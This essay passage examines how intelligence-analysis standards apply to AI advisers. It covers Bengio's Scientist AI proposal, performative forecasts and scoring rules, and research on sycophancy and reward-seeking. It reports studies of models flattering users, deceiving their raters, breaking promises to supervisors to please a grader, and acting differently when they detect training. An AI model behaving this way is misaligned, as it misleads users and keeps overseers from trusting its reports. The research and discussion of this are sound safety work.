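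The council's position has since weakened for more ordinary reasons to do with staffing. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* that an acting director removed roughly fifty ODNI staff in less than a week in June 2026. By November the CIA was reluctant to lend the council analysts, according to Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026). The council depends on other agencies for staff, so they can weaken it without changing its assessments.

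### AI-assisted analysis under the same standards

Directive 203 does not mention artificial intelligence, but it applies to every analytic product, so a report drafted by an AI model has to meet the same thirteen requirements as one written by a person. Analysts must describe their methods as well as their sources, so they should presumably disclose a model's part in reaching an important judgment.

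The sourcing rules carry over easily to text written by a model, since a reviewer can still open the cited document and see whether it supports the sentence. The rule on objectivity is harder to apply, because it requires analysts to be aware of "their own assumptions and reasoning". An analyst who adopts a model's conclusion can examine the reasons in its output but may not know whether those reasons produced the conclusion.

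Meeting some of the other requirements also becomes weaker evidence of careful work when a model writes the assessment. A person who writes a good section on alternatives has usually thought about them, though perhaps only after making up his mind. A model can produce such a section in seconds for any conclusion, so reviewers would learn less from its presence and have to check whether the alternatives affected the judgment. One way is to give the model evidence that favours an alternative and see whether its stated odds change.

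The number of reports would be a problem too. With three raters per report, an office that writes 100 reports a year needs 300 ratings, and it would need 3,000 if AI let it write 1,000 reports. The office could rate only a random sample or use other models as raters, but models with similar training may make the same errors, which averaging their scores would not remove.

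## Scientist AI: a proposal to separate an AI's knowledge from anyone's goals

Reviewers of an AI-written assessment can read its sources and arguments, but they cannot see whether the model's training has slanted its conclusion. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes training a system, called Scientist AI, that would explain and predict events without preferring one outcome to another, and so would have no incentive to slant its conclusions. Yoshua Bengio, the lead author, is a Montreal computer scientist who helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI.

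Scientist AI is probably the AI design closest to Kent's analyst, who supplies knowledge and leaves the choice to others. The proposal does not make this comparison itself, since its model is an idealised scientist. It goes further than Kent in one respect, by holding that an AI could meet Lippmann's condition that investigators have no stake in their readers' success.

The proposal is meant to make AI safer. Developers train most current models to imitate human text, then reward them for answers and actions that score well. Bengio and colleagues argue that imitation can pass on human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewards can teach a model to deceive the people rewarding it. In their account, an agent needs intelligence, ways of acting on the world, and goals to be dangerous. Scientist AI would have intelligence but no goals, and its only actions would be stating probabilities.

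### From theories to probabilities

The system has two parts. The first, the world model, generates theories about what caused the observed data. It gives more weight to theories that make the data probable and less to theories that take longer to state. Each extra bit of length halves the weight.

Suppose two theories explain why governments of a certain kind fall. One takes 20 bits to write down and the other 23, so the shorter one starts with eight times the weight. But the longer one makes the data four times as probable, which cuts the ratio to two to one and leaves weights of two-thirds and one-third.

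The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by taking a weighted average of the theories' predictions. If the shorter theory gives a government a 10 per cent chance of falling this year and the longer one gives it 70 per cent, the answer is 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 70, or 30 per cent. Ordinary training can settle on either theory alone, and the model will then report 10 or 70 per cent with too much confidence. The Cuba analysts made a similar mistake when they relied almost entirely on the theory that Khrushchev knew how Washington would react.

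No computer can list every theory, so a neural network has to approximate the average. It would train on examples that the world model generates, as many as available computing power allows. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect more computing power to make the answers more accurate, though it would not make up for missing evidence.

The system must also learn from text full of errors and lies. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes first converting most of this text into records of who said what, where and when. The system would accept as fact that the Flat Earth Society made a certain claim in 2025, and treat the truth of the claim as a separate question. Kent would have approved, since the wartime office that graded the French official's speech about Oran had not separated these two questions.

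### Why the answers should be honest

Once developers fix the data and the starting weights, each well-posed question has one correct probability, and training moves the system towards it. Developers don't reward an answer for pleasing a user or for what happened after someone read it. Under the proposal, they also may not choose between versions of the system by how events turned out after release. Those events can enter the data for a later version, but only as ordinary observations. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariant training.

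They use "honest" narrowly, to mean that the system reports what the evidence supports without trying to influence anyone. An honest answer can still be wrong, so the Cuba estimate may well have been honest by this definition.

The argument also assumes that nobody has picked the data or the starting weights to steer the answers. This is a large assumption for political subjects. Arthur Schlesinger objected to the social sciences on the grounds that choosing which facts to study is already a value judgment, and so is choosing which data to train on. Training the AI without rewarding it for pleasing anyone would remove one source of politicization, but a government that controlled the data could still control many of the conclusions.

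### What LawZero has done since

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. LawZero's main result on Scientist AI so far is the 2026 paper, a mathematical case that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. The paper is theoretical. For example, it sets requirements for the program that would separate claims from facts but does not supply one. LawZero also lists an experiment on existing language models, in which models from three families could often identify with perfect accuracy the sentence where researchers had disturbed their internal activity. The experiment did not test Scientist AI, but it matters for safety because a model that can detect training might behave differently during it.

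The central theorem says that

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with about the same error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody can yet calculate either number directly.

The authors expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine the system checking a mental-health chatbot's replies. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the system might have to misjudge 100 critical replies to each of them. If 1 per cent of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01 to the power 10,000, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

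They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But the number is so small because the illustration treats the mistakes as independent. If one untrained predictor in a thousand had a single misconception about manipulation that caused all 10,000 mistakes, R would be at least one in a thousand. A shared assumption similarly undermined the Cuba estimate. They concede that their argument weakens if predictors can make the harmful mistakes without lowering their training score much.

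They do suggest testing the design by checking whether a question gets the same probability after someone rephrases or translates it, and by searching many trained predictors for dangerous ones. Finding several would refute the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, though finding none would not prove it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or more capable agents that people build on top of the predictor.

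### Two forecasts that both come true

Kendall's complaint about treating the future as a printed tape is a serious objection even to a perfectly honest Scientist AI. When people act on a forecast, they can change the event it describes, so the event may have no single probability until someone decides what to announce. Researchers call such forecasts performative predictions.

Take a bank that people are starting to doubt, and suppose that:

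- if nobody publishes a forecast, the chance of a run on the bank is 30 per cent;
- if a trusted AI publishes a figure below 25 per cent, most depositors relax and the chance is 20 per cent;
- if it publishes 25 per cent or more, depositors hurry to withdraw their money and the chance is 95 per cent.

Only two published forecasts, 20 per cent and 95 per cent, would be exactly right. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call a forecast a fixed point if it still matches the forecaster's beliefs once it has been made. Both of these forecasts are fixed points, so the forecaster cannot use evidence about the bank to choose between them.

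Scoring forecasts by their accuracy can make this worse. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the expected score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the calm forecast and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the alarming one. A system trained to get the best score would therefore announce 95 per cent and start the run, because a near-certain run is easier to predict than one with a 20 per cent chance.

A forecaster can even get a better expected score by announcing a number that it expects to be false. Suppose a different bank has a 20 per cent chance of a run when the forecast is zero, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises that chance by five points. The only accurate forecast is 40 per cent, with an expected score of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the forecaster announces zero, the chance of a run is 20 per cent and the expected score is 0.20, which is better because lower scores are better.

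Standard scoring rules fail here because they assume that forecasts don't affect the events they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes McCarthy stating that assumption in 1956. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that the usual rules can reward an expert for manipulating the outcome, and constructed a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in his model. Oesterheld and colleagues found that when an event has two possible outcomes and the forecast has limited influence, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to a fixed point. They proved that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. Most foreign policy questions have more than two, and even a perfect rule of this kind would not determine which of the first bank's two fixed points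 to announce.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a way to remove an AI system's incentive to manipulate its readers. A machine occasionally and randomly hides the system's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer automatically. Answers that people read earn nothing, so the system gets its best score by answering every question as if nobody will see the answer.

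The design produces scores slowly. If the machine hides one answer in a hundred, the developers need a million questions to collect 10,000 scores. The design also works only for questions a machine can mark, such as whether a bank failed, and not for judgments such as whether a reform was wise.

In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues adapt the idea by asking the system to imagine that its answer will be deleted immediately or will have no effect on the world. This avoids having to hide anything, but nobody can check the imagined case against events. The imagined case must also be consistent with what the system knows, because if its probability is zero, the calculation divides zero by zero and any answer will fit. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have a second copy of the system judge whether releasing the answer could do harm.

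The first bank is an example of the harm to the user. If nobody reads the forecast, the correct estimate of the chance of a run is 30 per cent. If the central bank publishes that figure, depositors panic and the chance rises to 95 per cent, even though the system had no motive to cause a run.

A finance minister who reads the 30 per cent in private is better off, because he learns what the risk is if he acts as he would have without the forecast. This suits warnings, which people hope to prove false by acting on them, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out. It also avoids the scoring problem that made good warnings look like false alarms in the Bogotá example. But the minister still does not know whether guaranteeing deposits would help. He also cannot simply read the 30 per cent as the risk of doing nothing, because it includes a guess about what he would do unadvised.

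By 2026 Bengio and colleagues had added another method. The system works out what would happen if it released each possible answer, and separate code looks for answers that would remain true after release. At the first bank, 20 and 95 per cent pass this test and 30 per cent fails. The code then chooses between the answers that pass, using rules that people have written and audited. For example, a rule that prefers the answer with the lower risk of harm would lead it to announce 20 per cent.

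Most people would accept that choice for a bank, but elections are harder. Suppose that announcing a 60 per cent chance for either of two candidates would bring that candidate enough donations to make the forecast true. There is no factual reason to prefer one announcement over the other, so whoever writes the rule for choosing between them helps one of the candidates. The system could refuse to answer, and the 2025 proposal suggests withholding forecasts that would influence elections.

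In the safety case for Scientist AI, withholding an answer is generally the cautious option, though some situations need separate analysis. Intelligence warnings are one of them, because officials can't prepare for a danger they don't hear about.

### Asking what would happen if

A system without goals could still, in principle, make Kendall's contingent predictions. Scientist AI's theories concern causes, and the 2026 design lets users ask what would follow from an action. This is a different question from what usually happens when people take that action. Invented figures for American wheat shipments to 200 governments show why:

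| | Fell after receiving wheat | Fell without wheat |
|---|---|---|
| Shaky governments | 45 of 90 | 7 of 10 |
| Stable governments | 1 of 10 | 18 of 90 |
| All governments | 46 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

Among shaky governments, 50 per cent of those that received wheat collapsed, compared with 70 per cent of those that did not. Among stable ones, the rates were 10 and 20 per cent. The totals in the bottom row make wheat look dangerous because Washington sent most of it to governments that were already in trouble. If nothing else influenced who received wheat, a government equally likely to be shaky or stable would have a 30 per cent chance of falling with wheat and a 45 per cent chance without it.

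The system should give those same two numbers to an official who wants the government to survive and to one who wants it to fall. It needs to predict the effect of wheat, and the officials can judge for themselves which result is better. An analyst, human or artificial, can therefore make Kendall's kind of prediction without sharing the reader's goals.

The AI's answer is only as good as the theory behind it, and people can still observe only the outcome of the choice actually made. The proposal by Bengio and colleagues also requires that the causes at work in the past continue to operate. That is a safe assumption in physics, but in politics a new leader or weapon may change how a government reacts. Averaging over theories helps only if at least one of them allows for that change.

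### Who chooses the actions to ask about

Someone has to think of sending wheat before the system can estimate the effect. Kent let analysts compare courses of action when policymakers asked, and Scientist AI would follow much the same rule. It keeps no memory from one question to the next, so unlike Kent's road contractor, it could not learn a user's problem over weeks of conversation unless the user included the earlier conversation in each new question. If the officer at Algiers had asked it for the depth of the harbour, it could have answered correctly without mentioning the wine barrels.

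Under the 2025 proposal, the system would generate questions by suggesting experiments that are likely to reduce uncertainty about which theory is right. That is useful to a scientist, but a result can settle an argument between theories without changing any decision. Someone planning an invasion can instead have to change the plan because of a minor fact about the docks.

Kendall also wanted analysts to look for ways of reaching a chosen outcome. A user could get something similar by writing a program that queries Scientist AI about a thousand possible actions and lists the ones most likely to keep De Gaulle out of power. This would put a goal in the program while leaving the predictor without one. If the program also carried out the best action, observed the result and queried the predictor again, the two together would be an agent, as Bengio and colleagues warn. They propose a guardrail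 for such programs that would use the predictor to estimate the risk of harm, which people would have to define, and block dangerous steps.

Searching also magnifies errors. Suppose none of the thousand actions has any effect, and the system's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The best-looking action will then appear to help by about 16 points. Bengio and colleagues call such finds "false treasures" that exist only in the model, and expect averaging over many theories to reduce them. An approximate average would probably leave some, so the official should ask for a fresh estimate of the winning action, preferably from a system with different data.

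The official would also need to know what the program had searched for and which actions it had left out. A planner who wrote the program could leave wheat off the list, and an elected leader who saw only the results would never learn that wheat had been an option. Kendall had the same worry about intelligence that went no further than Kennan's planning staff. Keeping goals out of the predictor does not remove this problem, because the planner's choices are in the program that queries it.

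## AI assistants trained to serve the user

Companies train today's AI assistants to help users achieve their goals, so the assistants are closer to Kendall's analyst than Scientist AI would be. An official can tell an assistant what she wants to achieve, what constraints she faces and when she has to decide, and it may suggest steps she had not considered. But companies also train assistants partly on people's approval, and Kendall never explained how to keep an analyst honest when he depends on pleasing his reader.

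This kind of training can produce sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to tell users what they want to hear even when it is untrue or bad for them. Sycophancy closely resembles politicization, but it does not require pressure from a superior.

### How ratings reward agreement

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI starts with a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it further on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers prompts, reward signals score the answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules, and whether users like it.

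Users' approval is a useful signal when they can see for themselves that an answer is wrong, as when a computer program won't run, but much less useful when they can't. Suppose users ask a hundred questions on which they already have opinions, and seventy of those opinions are right. They can't check the answers, so they approve of 90 per cent of those that agree with them and 50 per cent of those that don't. A model that always agrees is right 70 times and gets 90 approvals. A second model is right nine times in ten, whether or not the user is. It agrees with the user 66 times, disagrees 34 times, and gets about 76 approvals. Training on approval alone would favour the first model, which makes three times as many mistakes.

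### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

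The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of a user. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A modest change in weights can have this effect. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal gives a frank answer 80 points and a flattering one 60, while the approval signal gives the frank answer 50 and the flattering one 90. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 74 to 66. If it counts for two-fifths, the flattering answer scores higher, 72 to 68, and training starts pushing the model toward flattery.

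Before releasing the update, OpenAI had run automated evaluations of the model's behaviour. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions, and they seemed to like it. That comparison was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to the training, so a model that had learned to win approval would also do well in the test.

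Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose the good numbers over the testers' unease, which it later called "the wrong call". In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even when users liked the model and the only evidence against it was testers' impressions.

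The company published this explanation within a week of the rollback and called it an early assessment. The explanation does not separate the effects of the different changes, so the thumbs-up signal is a likely but unproven cause.

### How often models side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eleven models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. It used 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 2,000 posts by people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly and been judged in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

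Human advisers endorsed the user in 39 per cent of the requests for advice, and the models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The models also endorsed 51 per cent of the Reddit users whom the forum had condemned, and 47 per cent of the harmful actions. The Decoder describes one of the Reddit cases, in which someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply was that visitors to a park without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

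Cheng and colleagues write that models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than people did. This figure seems to be in percentage points, since the forum's rate was zero and nothing can be 49 per cent more than zero. The rates also exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticised the user, which left only 885 of a typical model's 3,027 answers to requests for advice.

The Reddit result is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. The researchers picked only disputes in which the user was wrong, and a model that guessed at random would also have endorsed about half of those users. A stricter test would be to describe the same dispute from each person's side and count how often a model told both that they were right. But poor judgment alone can't easily explain why the models endorsed users far more often than human advisers did when the users made ordinary requests for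 advice.

### Users prefer the flattering answer

The same researchers ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four disputes, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model the researchers had made either sycophantic or critical.

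Participants who got the flattering version felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 62 and 43 per cent in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 28, 21 and 10 per cent. Half of them apologised or admitted fault in letters to the other person, compared with three-quarters of those who had read criticism.

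They nevertheless rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality. In the two experiments that compared styles of AI reply and live chats, they also trusted the model more and were 13 per cent more inclined to use it again. Training can pick up a small preference when it runs in the same direction across many thousands of ratings, even if the difference might not matter to one reader.

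Telling people that an AI had written the reply lowered their opinion of the reply but did not protect them from its influence. Flattery had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, and many described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair". These findings suggest that users may not discount an AI's agreement as they might discount a courtier's. Kent wanted analysts to earn a reputation for neutrality so that policymakers would believe them, but an adviser who has that reputation without deserving it does more harm than one whose readers know he is trying to please.

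The experiments had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to take neutral replies as agreement. They therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. The disputes were also personal and fairly minor, whereas an official choosing a policy may have colleagues who will object, although in 1962 the president's Soviet experts all agreed with the estimate on Cuba.

### Whether newer models do better

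Cheng and colleagues tested GPT-4o and models of about the same age, so their rates are not a guide to current assistants. Anthropic, which makes Claude, published more recent figures in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). Its researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these, but in 25 per cent of conversations about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

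The rate was 18 per cent when users pushed back against Claude's answer and 9 per cent when they didn't. This suggests that learning the user's opinion makes the model more likely to defer to it, but users may also push back more on subjects where a frank answer is harder to give. Pushback can also affect answers about plain facts. According to TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that users who kept objecting could get chatbots to repeat that the Earth is flat. One of the universities says companies have made substantial changes since the study.

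Anthropic used the patterns of pushback it had found to write practice conversations about relationships for its next models. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. Anthropic then tested the new models by having them continue real conversations in which older models had flattered the user. The earlier replies were presented as the new models' own, which makes it harder for a model to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic answers about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and did better on other subjects too.

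That is a real improvement, though Anthropic concedes it can't say how much came from the new practice conversations, because many other things changed between the two models. Claude also did the grading in both training and the test. If all versions of Claude overlook the same subtle kind of flattery, the new model could have learned to use it, and the test would not have revealed it. OpenAI's test had a similar weakness when it relied on users' approval.

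### Models that work for the grader

An automated process called the grader scores a model's answers. The model might learn a more general habit than flattery, which is to work out which answers the grader will score highly and give those. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves just like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty.

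Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish a model that seeks reward from its grader from one that follows its developers. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents with opposite claims. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If the model followed its developers, the copy trained on documents saying that the leadership preferred honesty would break the promise less often.

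The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, tried this on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across fourteen coding tests, later versions also sided more with the grader on average, even on trivial matters such as the style of quotation marks, although the trend was stronger in some tests.

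They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and a version of it that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. The models' beliefs about the grader shifted the ordinary version's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average and the cheating version's by 86.

The o3 versions had received no safety training, so these are not the rates one would expect from the o3 that OpenAI released. The experiment does show that reinforcement learning can teach a model to put its grader ahead of its users and developers.

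Kent feared that analysts would slant their work for the head of the office, and Kendall's critics could fear that they would slant it for the reader. A reward-seeking AI may instead slant its work toward whatever is rewarded. If users' ratings determine its reward, it will flatter them, and if reviewers reward long sections on alternatives, it will write those. Moving such a system closer to the user or further away will not make it honest, because it will still follow the grader. Højmark and colleagues add that such a model may score well on honesty tests without being reliably honest when nobody is grading it.

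### What an assistant gains from knowing the user's aims

An assistant that knows nothing about the user has the same problem as the analysts who described the port of Algiers but left out the wine barrels. Its answer can be correct without helping the user decide. It may also give general advice better suited to someone with more money, more time or a different goal.

Knowing more about the user can make an assistant more honest. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the messages themselves were not clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. It could not have given that answer from the messages alone. Anthropic reports that its newer models were generally better at looking beyond a user's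 first description of a problem, but it gives only a few examples and does not measure how much the advice improved.

Information about the user can also do harm. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this was widespread. Memory can include the budget and deadline an adviser needs to know, but also the user's politics and favourite plan, which make it easier to guess what she wants to hear.

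### OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2026

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models have to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

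OpenAI calls faithfulness to intent the foundation of its approach. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length a passage that warns against two mistakes. The first is following instructions only literally, or aiming for immediate approval, which fails people in cases they didn't foresee. The second is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which replaces that person's judgment with the model's. OpenAI wants the model to point out overlooked consequences and opportunities, for example when a user is about to send an angry email, and then leave the decision to the user.

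This goes beyond what Kent allowed, since his analysts were to compare courses of action only when policymakers asked. Kendall would have approved of an adviser who points out opportunities the reader has missed. Both men would have agreed that the reader should choose.

The guidance on honesty is closer to Kent's view. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), models should be truthful about their knowledge, actions and uncertainty, and should normally approach questions objectively. Users and developers may ask for a particular perspective, but a model should not adopt one merely because the user seems to want it.

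Users often reveal their aims and their hopes in the same sentence, which makes the two hard to separate. An official might write, "We need this loan guarantee to keep their navy out." The assistant should use her goal of keeping the navy out, but ignore her hope of hearing that the guarantee is needed. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. The official's sentence would make a better example than most, because the assistant should accept her goal and question her plan.

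Developers' power to set a model's perspective also raises concerns about its use in government. An agency that builds an assistant for its staff counts as a developer, so it could instruct the model to argue for the agency's policy. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) encouraged such organisations to follow OpenAI's transparency principles but did not require them to. An official might then mistake the office's "line", as Kent called it, for an independent answer.

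OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully behave as the Spec describes. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented tests of how well the models follow the Spec, but the paper appeared in March, seven months before the revision.

### Separating the facts from the advice

As a compromise, Kent proposed keeping analysts in a separate organisation but making them thoroughly familiar with their readers' problems. Users of an AI assistant could try something similar by dividing the work between two sessions that share no memory. In the factual session, the user asks the model to estimate what would happen under each option, without saying which answer they prefer. In the advice session, the model takes those estimates as fixed and advises the user based on their aims and what they would have to give up.

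The small country in the example may let a rival's navy use its main port, and it has a large debt due in June. An official favours an American loan guarantee and wants help making the case for it. Before anyone consults the model, a colleague rewrites her request as a neutral question, asking how likely the country is to sign a naval agreement within two years if the United States does nothing, if it guarantees a loan, or if it persuades the country's creditors to postpone the debt.

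The colleague leaves out the official's preference but includes the practical limits, such as the size of the guarantee and the earliest date Congress could approve it. If the money can't arrive until August, a guarantee that would have worked in May may be useless by then, and a model that isn't given the date will produce a correct estimate for a plan that can't be carried out.

Suppose the factual session gives chances of 60, 35 and 45 per cent. The official then tells the advice session that she rates the harm from a naval agreement at 100, from the guarantee at 30 (counting both the risk of default and the anger of a neighbouring ally), and from postponing the debt at 5.

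| Option | Chance of an agreement | Cost of the option | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60% | 0 | 60 |
| Guarantee the loan | 35% | 30 | 65 |
| Postpone the debt | 45% | 5 | 50 |

Her preferred plan is the worst of the three, even though it does the most to keep the navy out. If she thought an agreement would be three times as bad, the losses would be 180, 135 and 140, and the guarantee would be the best choice. Her priorities affect the advice, as Kendall would have wanted, but not the estimates.

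Suppose the assistant had instead worked in a single session that included what the official hoped for, and had put the chance of an agreement with the guarantee at 15 per cent instead of 35. The expected loss from the guarantee would fall to 45, making the guarantee look better than postponing the debt. The official would have no way of noticing, because the arithmetic would still be right and the answer would be the one she expected.

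To keep the separation useful, the advice session must not change the estimates, and the official should see the factual session's full answer in case the advice leaves out an awkward part. If she thinks of another plan, such as adding aid for the offended neighbour, her colleague can send a new neutral question to the factual session. Someone should also keep a record of every attempt. If estimates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, an official who asks the question ten times and keeps the most favourable answer will make her plan look about 8 points better, even if nobody lies.

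A tester can check whether hiding the user's preference matters without waiting to see what the country does. The tester asks the model the same factual question many times, sometimes adding that the user hopes the guarantee will work, sometimes that she hopes it will fail, and sometimes nothing. If the average estimates differ, the model is adjusting them to suit the user. Højmark and colleagues used the same logic when they gave two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader. This test measures only bias towards the user, so a model could pass it and still be wrong about the port.

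### Questions that already contain the user's aims

The separation fails when the question itself favours the answer the user wants. Suppose the official's colleague had asked about only two options, the guarantee and doing nothing. The estimates would have been just as accurate, but the best option would have been missing. The factual session could have suggested postponing the debt if it had been given the goal of keeping the navy out. It is therefore better to include the goal and withhold only the user's preferred way of reaching it.

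The choice of deadline is harder to neutralise. A guarantee may only delay the naval agreement until the next large debt falls due. It cuts the chance of an agreement within two years from 60 to 35 per cent, but it might cut the chance within ten years only from 70 to 65. If an official asks about two years, an honest answer will make her plan look five times as effective as it would over ten. The definition of the outcome matters too, since a plan that prevents a permanent base may do nothing to stop warships from visiting. These choices depend on what the official cares about, so a factual session can't settle them.

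A capable model can sometimes guess the preference even when it is hidden. Anyone who followed the news in early 2025 could guess which answer about Venezuela and Tren de Aragua would help the administration, and so could a model with access to that news. Removing the names of the country and the gang would hide the preference better, but it would also keep the model from using most of its information about them.

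In that case, the goal and the preferred answer were also nearly the same, so telling the model that the administration hoped to use the Alien Enemies Act would have revealed the answer the White House wanted.

Hiding the user's wishes also doesn't remove habits the model has already learned. A model trained on approval may be too optimistic about any plan a question mentions, on the assumption that people usually ask about plans they like. The factual session would then need a model with different training, such as Scientist AI, or at least a correction for the optimism.

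As a safeguard, the official can ask an opponent of the guarantee to write a second version of the question, with his own options, deadline and definition of success. If the answers to both versions favour the guarantee, she can be more confident that her wording did not produce the result. If the answers differ, she can change one item at a time until she finds the cause. If the deadline is the cause, she has to decide whether two years without a foreign navy in the port are worth what she would give up for them.
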